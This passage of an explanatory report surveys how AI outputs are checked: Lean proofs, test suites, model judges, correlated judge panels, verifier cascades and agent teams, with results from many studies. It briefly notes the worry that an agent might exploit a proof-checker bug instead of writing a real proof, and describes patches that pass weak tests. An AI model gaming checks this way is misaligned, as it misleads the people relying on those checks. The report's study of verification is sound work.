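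Reading the statement can be a lot of work. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem in algebra, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He also notes that in about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

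The checking software can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. Running several independent checkers reduces the risk, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, which the Lean community used on the Riemann proof.

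### Test suites

A test shows what code does when it runs, while a model reading the code can only predict this. But the test covers only the inputs it uses. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways faulty code can pass. Some tests never run the code that a patch affects, and others run it but accept output that is only superficially right.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a faulty patch to Django, a framework for building websites, that passed every test. The patch changed a function called escape() but omitted a necessary change to urlize(), which processes web addresses later on. The tests checked only the output of escape(). *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to coding tasks whose original tests were too weak. In one set of 26 such tasks, the new tests exposed 92 faulty patches among 584 that had passed the original tests, or about 16%. In another set of 23, they exposed 170 of 599, or about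 28%.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model's patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are real problems reported in open-source software. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which each accepted patch failed but the developers' own fix worked. Patches for only 58.2% of the 500 tasks also passed this audit, so it overturned almost a third of the patches that the tests had accepted. Some of those may have been reasonable alternatives to the developers' fix, since a bug report rarely specifies every detail of the right behaviour.

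A formal specification can close this gap by stating what the code must do on every permitted input. A program can then prove that the code meets the specification, subject to assumptions about the existing functions the code calls. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct specification, it resolved about 95% of the tasks. Some of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but the model resolved 6.9 percentage points more tasks with the specification than with that information alone.

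When the model had to write its own specification, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6% of tasks, no real improvement on the 85.0% baseline. In a separate audit, only 56% of self-written specifications passed. The most common fault was covering only part of the required behaviour, and a proof checker can't make up for requirements that the model left out. This fits the idea that checks help by adding information, since the supplied specifications drew on the developers' fix and the hidden tests, while the model's own drew only on the bug report and the existing code.

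### Retrieved sources

A verifier that looks up a source can find information that no model learned in training, such as a lease amendment signed last week. A source with a date could also help a model that accepts both an old fact and its replacement tell which is current. But the source may be wrong or out of date, and a language model usually decides whether it supports the claim. *The Confidence Dichotomy* found that noisy search results made agents overconfident. A scaffold can reduce the risk of error by requiring the model to quote the exact passage that supports the claim and having a program confirm that the passage appears in the document. This would catch an invented quotation but not a misreading of a real one.

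### Model judges

A second model can help even if it has no more evidence than the first, as long as it makes different mistakes or reads a record of the work that shows test output and error messages. The second model usually scores each candidate, for example 4 out of 5.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use information that this kind of scoring throws away. A model assigns a probability to every possible score, but an ordinary judge keeps only the most likely one. Suppose a judge is 55% likely to give one solution a 5 and 45% likely to give it a 4. For another solution, the probabilities are 90% and 10%. An ordinary judge gives both a 5. Averaging the possible scores gives 4.55 and 4.90, so the second solution ranks higher. The formula is

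score = Σ p(g) × g, summed over every score g on the scale.

The method uses a 20-point scale. It repeats each evaluation and averages the results over three criteria: whether the work meets all the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors.

Kwok and colleagues tested this on pairs of successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench V2. The ordinary judge tied on 26.7% of pairs, while the averaged scores never tied. Increasing the number of score tokens from one to 20 raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Running 16 evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, while the best single criterion gave 76.4%. Repetition averages out random variation in the scores but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

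Removing ties makes the improvement look larger than it is. In one task, two agents tried to speed up a slow database query. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared its output with the new query's. The other never checked its query against the real database. Over 100 evaluations, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Tossing a coin to break the ties would have made it right about 56 times. The averaged score was right 69 times with a five-point scale and 77 times with a 20-point scale. But with the 20-point scale it preferred the failed attempt 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did.

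To choose among N candidates, a scaffold could compare every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this by arranging the candidates in a random circle and comparing neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so any preference for one position cancels out on average. The k candidates that do best become pivots, and the judge compares every candidate with them. Each comparison awards a fraction of a win that depends on the difference in scores, and the candidate with the highest average wins. The total is

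N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons. With 20 candidates and three pivots, that is 74 instead of 190.

On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of tasks with one attempt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, judged five attempts and chose one, the success rate rose to 86.5%, so a judge doesn't have to be as capable as the model it checks. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the candidates came from three different models with an average success rate of 76.1%. The judge raised this to 78.2%, out of a possible 84.4%. The best of the three models scored 76.8% alone, so the gain over using only that model was 1.4 points. In both tests, the judge achieved less than half of the improvement possible with perfect selection.

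### A spreadsheet agent in production

Commercial systems often combine several of these checks, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) tries to separate the contributions in Leni, an AI business analyst. Dastidar works with the company that makes Leni and describes the study as a vendor's evaluation of its own system.

Leni, a system built on Claude Opus 4.6, solved 91.25% of the 400 spreadsheet tasks in SpreadsheetBench Verified. The model itself had scored 80.25% on the public leaderboard. That baseline used a minimal prompt and was not rerun in Leni's setup, so the 11-point difference includes the effect of better instructions and tools. Without its separate verification loop, Leni scored 89.75%, so the loop added only 1.5 points, or six tasks.

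In the loop, Claude edits a workbook and the office program LibreOffice recalculates every formula. A small model trained for the job then compares the results with the request. If it finds a problem, Claude tries to fix it. The recalculation provides new information because Claude's editing software doesn't compute formulas.

The loop ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the resulting workbooks had errors. The verifier flagged eight of these and none of the 357 correct workbooks, so its false-reject rate was zero and its false-accept rate was 80%. Acceptance raised the chance that a workbook was correct only from 89.9% to 91.8%. Recalculation can expose a formula that gives an unexpected value, but it can't show that Claude misunderstood the request. Dastidar has not yet classified the 32 missed errors, so we don't know how many came from misunderstood requests.

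When Claude did the comparison itself, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar takes this as evidence that an independent observer matters. But the result comes from a single run, and the small model had also received special training. Testing a different large model without that training would help show whether the independence or the training made the difference.

Dastidar also gives a formula for a verifier that triggers repairs. Let c be the share of wrong answers it flags and r the share of those that the repair fixes. Let f now be the false-reject rate, and b the share of wrongly rejected answers that the repair spoils. If accuracy starts at a, it changes by

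(1 − a)cr − afb.

The earlier break-even calculation also applies when a verifier decides which answers to revise. A verifier that rarely rejects right answers protects them, even if the repair step would often spoil them. For Leni, 10% of answers were wrong, the verifier flagged 20% of those (c), and the repair step fixed 75% of the flagged ones (r), so the formula gives the observed gain of 1.5 points. Repairing all eight flagged workbooks instead of six would have saved only two more tasks. Flagging all 40 errors would have saved 24 more than the original six at the same repair rate, although the missed errors may be harder to fix.

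### When correct feedback doesn't help

A model may still fail to fix an error after a verifier identifies it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The models answered nine sets of questions, including competition maths, graduate-level science and trivia. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. The scaffold hid the final answer from the model, which could try again up to ten times.

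Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models stayed below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the correct feedback, by 15–25% on the AIME 2024 maths competition and 3–8% on the science questions in GPQA. An AI annotator, whose labels matched human ones 96% of the time, classified the problems that Claude still got wrong. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures, depending on the test and the version of Claude, to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback.

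Detailed feedback helped. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy on AIME to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than feedback that only marked the answer wrong. But on multiple-choice questions, models often repeated the same one or two options even after feedback that those were wrong. Trying a different option each time would guarantee the right answer to a four-option question by the fourth attempt.

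The researchers tested several possible causes and found that resistance was unrelated to the model's confidence, its likely familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Discarding answers that the model had already tried improved the results, but they still fell short of the target. Different models got stuck on different questions, so sending a rejected task to another model may work better than asking the same one again. On trivia, some of the apparent resistance may be ignorance, because a hint that leaves out the answer can't always supply a missing fact.

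*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by using requirements that a program can check exactly. The 19 models had to write text with, for example, a set number of words, certain words in certain positions, or no forbidden words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. For length, the feedback gave the number of words to add or remove.

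Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, so the strongest models of 2026 rarely have trouble with this kind of feedback. The results don't show whether those models would also overcome the problem on difficult reasoning tasks, where feedback can identify a mistake without making the solution obvious.

Size alone didn't explain the differences. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, slightly more often than the 70-billion-parameter version. On length tasks, it also beat each of three other small models by 42 to 77 points when both models revised the same draft, so its advantage didn't come from better first drafts.

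Depending on the type of requirement, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Runs with more repetition in the first four revisions were less likely to succeed later. To test whether the conversation history was keeping models stuck, Jiang, Liu and colleagues deleted it, leaving only the task, the current draft and the feedback. On length tasks, this made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to escape the repetition on its next revision, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the increases were 49 and 5 points. With some other models and tasks, deleting the history made repetition harder to escape. A scaffold can detect a repeated draft by comparing the texts, and could then pass the task to another model or a person instead of using up the remaining revisions.

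## Why several checkers can count as two

AI models often make the same mistakes, so a second checker often adds less than its error rate suggests. A panel of nine AI judges can provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Verifiers that check an answer one after another have a similar problem, because the only errors that reach the later ones are those the earlier ones missed.

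### The effective number of votes

Two checkers have correlated errors if they are wrong on the same items more often than chance would produce. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 32% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10% (0.32 × 0.32). In general, if each judge has an error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

e^2 + ρe(1 − e).

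A correlation of 0.39 between two judges' errors raises the chance that both are wrong to about 19%. When the first judge is wrong, the second is also wrong 59% of the time, instead of the 32% expected if their errors were independent.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as a correlated panel. The idea comes from survey sampling, where interviewing ten members of one household reveals less about a town than interviewing ten strangers. To derive the formula, record each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of that number. The average of n independent verdicts has variance v/n. If k judges all have correlation ρ with one another, the variance of their total is made up of k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing by k^2 gives the variance of their average:

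v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

Setting this equal to v/n and solving for n gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

A panel's effective number of votes falls from k when there is no correlation to one when the correlation is 1. As the panel grows, that number approaches 1/ρ. The formula measures how much averaging reduces the variation between judges, but not the accuracy of the majority, which also depends on how often each judge is right.

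### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and answered in one word whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right answer.

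The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The nine judges therefore had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges already had 1.96 on average. With the same average correlation, no panel could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

That limit assumes that each new judge's errors are as correlated with the panel's, on average, as the existing judges' errors are with each other. A tenth judge like that would raise the total from 2.18 to 2.21. A tenth judge whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it to 2.62, which is above the limit.

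The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. The average member was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was still better than a judge picked at random, and a developer would need labelled examples to know which judge was best. But when Kohli simulated judges with the same error patterns but independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

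Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%. Every judge was wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than majority labels on the pairs that split the panel, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

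Disputed labels may inflate the number of unanimous mistakes, but they don't explain the correlation among the judges. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, and on the rest, a judge counted as wrong may have given a defensible answer. But even on the 179 clearer pairs, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance. There the judges had 1.99 effective votes, and their majority was right 92.7% of the time, against 95.5% for the best judge.

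Judges may also fail together because some items are hard even for unrelated judges. Sorting the sentence pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges, and using ten groups explained 13.5%. Difficulty could account for more of the gap, since human disagreement may be a poor measure of what models find hard. Whatever the cause, voting can't correct errors that the judges share.

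Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three sets of such items. That comparison favours people because the estimate draws each human label at random from all the labels an item received, which removes the effect of any habits one person has across items.

The models are a more serious limitation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of the nine is among the strongest models of December 2026. The judges also answered without reasoning in the main test, but asking them to reason first lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2% and its effective votes to 1.94.

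### Gates in series

A scaffold can also use verifiers as gates, returning an answer only if every gate accepts it. If the gates make independent mistakes, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the same factor as in the single-verifier calculation, so k acceptances multiply the odds by that factor to the power k.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives an example where half the candidate answers are right. Each gate accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. Five independent gates would let through 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of the wrong answers, so 99.8% of the returned answers would be right.

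Real gates are likely to do worse because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 wrong answers, 750 are obvious and pass a gate 10% of the time, while 250 are subtle and pass 90% of the time. The first gate lets through 75 obvious errors and 225 subtle ones, or 30%. The errors that reach the second gate are therefore mostly subtle, and it lets through about 210 of the 300. The third lets through about 183 of those. Three independent gates with the same 30% rate would have let through 27.

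In general, let α be the chance that a gate accepts a particular wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that pass k gates is the average of α^k over all wrong answers. If a is the share of candidates that are right, and the gates accept every right answer, the share of returned answers that are right is

a / (a + (1 − a) × average of α^k).

The average of α^k is never smaller than the kth power of the average α, so assuming independence can make the gates look better than they are, but never worse.

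Han lets α vary according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its shape then depends only on f, the false-accept rate of a single gate, and ρ, the correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer. Of the wrong answers that have already passed j gates, the next gate accepts a share of

(f(1 − ρ) + jρ) / (1 − ρ + jρ).

With f and ρ both at 0.3, five successive gates accept 30%, 51%, 62%, 69% and 74% of the wrong answers that reach them. So 4.9% of wrong answers pass all five, about twenty times as many as with independent gates.

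| Gates | Share of returned answers that are right, independent gates | Share of returned answers that are right, correlated gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two columns start at the same value, so a developer who tests only one gate can't detect the problem. The difference appears when the developer uses that result to predict how a longer series of gates will perform.

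Some wrong answers may pass every gate every time, for example because all the gates rely on models that learned the same false fact. If such answers make up a share s of the wrong ones, the share of returned answers that are right can't exceed

a / (a + (1 − a)s).

When half the candidates are right and 10% of the wrong ones are undetectable, this ceiling is 90.9%. Adding more gates of the same kind can't raise it, however well they catch other errors.

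Extra gates can even lower reliability if they also reject right answers. In another of Han's examples, each gate on its own accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the first gate helps. The share of returned answers that are right rises from 69.0% after one gate to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. Most of the wrong answers that reach the sixth gate are ones that nearly always pass, so it accepts about 78% of them but only 76% of the right answers that reach it. By then, the first five gates have rejected 82% of all right answers.

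A developer can estimate the correlation by running a verifier twice on a set of known wrong answers. In the first example, 30% of wrong answers pass one check and 15.3% pass two, so the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3^2)/(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. The wrong answers should come from the model that the verifier will check in practice, because a verifier built on the same model may catch errors from other sources much more easily, as research on the self-correction blind spot suggests. Estimating the ceiling takes far more data. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer could hardly distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty could.

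Han validated the theory only on synthetic data. With eight simulated verdicts per wrong answer, the method predicted that 95.4% of returned answers would be right after five gates, and the true figure was 95.3%. The simulation used the same beta distribution that the method assumes, so the close match isn't evidence that real verifiers follow it.

### Asking the same model again

The theory fits best when all the gates are calls to one model, which is also the cheapest design to build. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how much information these repeated calls add. They asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four areas: factual claims paired with evidence, solutions to maths problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model gave a one-word verdict on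 every item four times, once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes.

Their measure of correlation differs from Kohli's. It treats each verdict as the result of a hidden score, and a judge approves if its score falls on one side of a cut-off. The score is

√ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × E,

where W is a component that all the judges share on that item and E belongs to one judge's vote alone. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between two judges' hidden scores. It is higher than the correlation between the verdicts themselves. For judges that are wrong half the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.41 on Kohli's scale, and somewhat less for more accurate judges.

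When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly, the median latent correlation between samples was 1.00 and the average was 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples lowered the loss, which combines false accepts and false rejections, by only 0.001 on average. A one-word verdict changes between samples only if the model is close to undecided, so the three votes were almost always identical.

Reasoning made the samples somewhat more varied. When five models reasoned before giving a verdict on 200 of the factual claims, the correlation between samples from the same model fell from 1.00 to 0.80, though the 95% interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.98. The drop fits the earlier finding that self-consistency needs reasoning that can vary. But when different open models reasoned about the same type of claim, the correlation between them was only 0.38, so a second model still added more information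 than a second sample.

Without reasoning, pairs of open models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6, which is close to what Kohli found once the scales are made comparable. Such a correlation limits even an infinitely large committee. Its majority vote averages out each judge's own component E but leaves the shared component W. If each judge is right with probability p, the majority is therefore wrong with probability

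Φ(−Φ^(−1)(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 leaves an error rate of about 14%, against 20% for one judge. If the judges were independent, the error rate would approach zero.

Actual committees showed similarly small gains. Li and Hai compared committees of three models with committees of 25. The larger committees reduced the loss from 0.245 to 0.194 on factual claims, from 0.527 to 0.458 on code and from 0.522 to 0.467 on misconceptions. On maths, the loss rose from 0.895 to 0.921. Many of the small models were close to guessing on that task, and adding more of them gave the committee little useful information.

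The study also helps answer the objection that Kohli's judges were old, because its 28 models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When the eight commercial models judged false answers based on common misconceptions, their average latent correlation was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.76 with it, a difference well within the uncertainty. Newer models therefore still seem to have the problem, at least on this task. Among eleven open models, reasoning reduced the estimated correlation in all four areas, although Kohli found the opposite on sentence pairs. The effect of reasoning may depend on the models and the task.

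### Weighting the votes and changing the threshold

A scaffold could try to get more out of a correlated panel by counting its votes differently. Kohli tried giving more weight to more accurate judges, and also tried a classical method that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting on any of four datasets. A third method, which accounted for the correlations, closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on another dataset.

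Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, got much better results from weighting. They combined nine models with at most 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions in maths, science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. A plain majority vote was right 63.0% of the time, 12 points below the best model's 75.0%. Sampling each model eight times and counting how often it gave each answer, instead of using only its top choice, raised accuracy to 71.4%. Weighting the models by reliability, estimated without an answer key, brought it to 76.9%.

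The members of this panel differed much more than Kohli's judges, whose error rates were all between 28% and 36%. The best small model overall solved 57.5% of the maths problems, while a model that was weak in other subjects solved 74.2%. Most of the weighted vote's advantage over the best single model came from maths, and on two of the four sources the vote did no better than that model. Weighting seems to help when some members can solve problems that others can't, but it can't do much to correct a wrong answer that most of the reliable members share.

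Changing the number of approvals required can help too. Li and Hai chose this threshold for each committee based on its members' error rates and the relative harm of false accepts and false rejections. Replacing majority voting with a threshold chosen as if errors were independent produced most of the gain, reducing the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it further, to 50.77.

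A stricter approval threshold isn't always better. Li and Hai show in theory that approval by all nine judges can be weaker evidence than approval by eight. This can happen if judges err together more often on bad items than on good ones. A good item then tends to draw an occasional rejection, while a bad item whose flaw all the judges miss gets unanimous approval. Unanimity may therefore be a warning sign in some panels, but a developer would need labelled examples to tell whether a given panel is one of them.

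### Does another model family help?

The evidence is weak for the common recommendation to use a checker from a different developer, which assumes that different training leads to different mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, barely above the average of 0.389 for models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel had. Kohli attributes this to the best judges making errors on the same hard items.

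Rozza and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Models with a common pre-training lineage gave the same wrong answer 42.0% of the time, 10.3 percentage points more than if their errors were independent. For models of different lineages, the figures were 43.9% and 11.6 points. The small difference between the groups is weak evidence because the first had only ten pairs, but there is no sign that a different lineage helped. Li and Hai also found no clear difference between same-family and different-family pairs after adjusting for the models' capability.

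A second model can still help, though its developer's name is a poor guide to which one will help most. These comparisons are between pairs of different models, from the same family or from different ones, so they don't test a second model against another call to the first. In Li and Hai's data, another call to the same model added almost no information, while a different model added some, whatever its family. *Too Consistent to Detect* also found that a second model could reveal mistakes that the first made in every sample.

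Measuring how differently models write may be a better guide. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a text compressor to compare the answers 38 models gave to 100 open-ended prompts. Two texts that share patterns take less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. To remove the effects of length and choice of characters, the method also compresses byte-shuffled versions of the texts and keeps only the differences that these versions don't predict. This measures how differently two models organise their text, without requiring labelled questions.

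On ten benchmarks, models that differed more on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation was a modest −0.22 after adjusting for capability and for differences in meaning. Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for other groups of similar capability.

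Choosing diverse models this way therefore removed about one in ten wrong answers, which is useful if the developer is already paying for five models. But when at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. The study covered only questions with a fixed answer, so it doesn't show whether the same measure would help developers choose a reviewer for an agent's code or documents.

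### Does another form of check help?

Checkers can also differ in how they examine an answer. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) tests a system of the same name that rewrites a solution as a series of small steps. Each step must rest on a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem, and a separate judge checks whether that justification accounts for everything that changed. An assumption that would go unnoticed in ordinary prose should then appear as a change with no justification.

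Saldivar and Slivinski ran Theoria on 185 expert questions from a verified subset of Humanity's Last Exam. It approved 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. For comparison, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex each gave every whole solution a confidence score, and the researchers kept the 105 highest-scoring answers from each. Of these, 97 were right for Claude Opus and 98 for Codex, so Theoria was no more accurate than a simple review by one model.

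The paper argues that the methods complement one another because they failed on different questions. Theoria, Opus or both approved a wrong answer on 14 questions, but both did so on only two of them, an overlap of 0.14. For Theoria and Codex, the overlap was four of 11, or 0.36. It was also four of 11 for Opus and Codex, even though those two did the same kind of review. Using different kinds of review therefore can't explain the low overlap on its own.

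The numbers are also too small to show whether the methods tend to approve the same wrong answers. The original solver got 30 of the 185 questions wrong, and in the overlap analysis each method approved seven or eight of those wrong answers. If each had picked these at random from the 30, any two methods would have shared about two. Theoria and Opus shared two and the other two pairs shared more, but a difference of two questions could easily be chance. The paper also says that no wrong answer was approved by both methods in a pair, yet its list includes two that all three approved.

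Combining the methods caught more errors but, as usual, lowered the yield. When both Theoria and Opus had to approve an answer, 74 of the 77 answers returned were right (96.1%), compared with 91.4% for Theoria alone. The yield fell from 57% to 42%.

A separate test gives better evidence because it kept the model the same and changed only the form of the check. Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 proofs and had GPT-5.5, with web search, review each proof both step by step and as a whole. The step-by-step check caught 90 errors and the whole-proof review caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where the step-by-step check caught 29 of 32 and the whole-proof review caught 20. The two did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. Planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own, so the detection rates could be lower in practice.

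The step-by-step check was the better detector in this test, but the two checks tended to miss the same errors. Both missed four errors, whereas independent checks would have both missed about one. From these counts, the correlation between their misses is about 0.4, much the same as between Kohli's judges, although this figure is rough because there were so few misses. How much a second check adds also depends on which one is already in place. The step-by-step check caught 12 of the 16 errors that the whole-proof review missed, while the whole-proof review caught only one of the five that the step-by-step check missed.

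## Teams of agents that divide and review work

Checkers that look at the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, but members of a team can each look at different evidence. One agent can read a company's accounts while another reads its contracts and a third searches the news. Whether this makes the final answer more reliable depends on how much of each agent's findings reaches the others. In the largest controlled comparison so far, teams performed anywhere from far better to far worse than a single agent, and about the same on average.

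### Dividing work is not checking it

Teams are usually made of subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as a separate copy of the model with its own context window, the text a model can consider at one time. The subagent starts without the history of the main conversation, does its task and returns only the result. It can also have narrower permissions, such as read-only access to files.

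Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a chain of bakeries is worth its price, and assigns one agent to read the leases, one the accounts and one the staff contracts. This divides the work but doesn't check it. If the agent reading the accounts misreads a loan, the others have no reason to notice. To check its work, another agent has to read the accounts too. The number of agents in a system is therefore a poor measure of how much checking it does.

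A worker agent that starts without any history is at a disadvantage because it needs to know what the others have decided. *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, a 2025 article by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes splitting a job among subagents and combining the results as fragile. In its example, subagents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One builds a background in the style of a different game, another builds a bird that doesn't match it, and the agent that combines the parts has to deal with both misunderstandings.

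A reviewer can also benefit from having no history with the work. UT Austin's *Orchestration patterns*, a set of lecture slides, recommends that a reviewer start from the changed code and not from the builder's account of it. According to the slides, a reviewer with a new context has no earlier approval or explanation to defend, though it isn't automatically smarter. It still needs the original request to tell whether the code does what the user wanted.

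### Four arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most of them with three workers.

With isolated workers, each agent works on the task alone, and a program then combines their outputs. The program can take a vote, but in this study it only joined the outputs together, without comparing them.

An orchestrator is an agent that splits up the task, sends the parts to workers, reads their reports and decides what to ask next. Kim and colleagues allowed up to five such rounds, with three steps per worker in each. The orchestrator can notice contradictions between reports, but it has to go back to the evidence to find what a worker left out.

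In peer debate, no agent directs the others. The agents work on the task, read one another's findings and revise their own (for three rounds in this study), then settle on a joint answer. A hybrid has an orchestrator and lets workers message each other.

When every agent can talk to every other, the number of possible lines of communication grows quickly, from three among three agents to 45 among ten. An orchestrator with ten workers needs only ten lines, one to each worker.

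### Debate against a plain vote

Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate for language models in 2023. Several copies of a model answer a question, then each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes an updated answer. With three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 77% to 85%.

Three agents answering over several rounds use many more model calls than one agent answering once, so a fair test compares debate with a vote over the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues ran this test later that year, in the paper that questioned self-correction. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time with one answer. A debate that used six answers per problem reached 83.2%, and a vote over six independent samples reached 85.3%. With nine answers, debate stayed at 83.0% while voting rose to 88.2%. Smit and colleagues also found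 in 2023 that debate didn't reliably beat self-consistency and that its results depended heavily on its settings.

Debate has trouble beating a vote, as a small example shows. Suppose two of three agents are right. If each agent adopts an answer picked at random from the three, the expected number of right answers after the round is still two. If every agent adopts the majority answer, the debate gives the same result as a vote. Debate does better only if right arguments persuade more agents than wrong ones do, which requires agents to recognise good arguments they didn't produce. Choi and colleagues proved a version of this result in 2025 for a model of debate in which agents update their beliefs from their peers' answers.

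These early experiments used questions that contain everything needed to answer them, so the debaters had only their reasoning to exchange. Agents with tools can also exchange evidence. One agent may find a web page that the others missed, and that page would not affect the outcome of a vote unless most of the agents had found it.

### What 260 configurations showed

Kim and colleagues tested their designs on tasks of this second kind. The 2026 revision of their paper covers 260 configurations, each of which is one model in one design on one benchmark. The models came from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 families, all weaker than the leading models of December 2026. Every design used the same prompts and tools and had a nominally equal computing budget.

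| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | about 55% (isolated) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) | about 21% (isolated) |
| WorkBench (office software) | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) | about 56% (isolated) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (isolated) |
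| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% (isolated) | 27.8% (orchestrator) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (isolated) |

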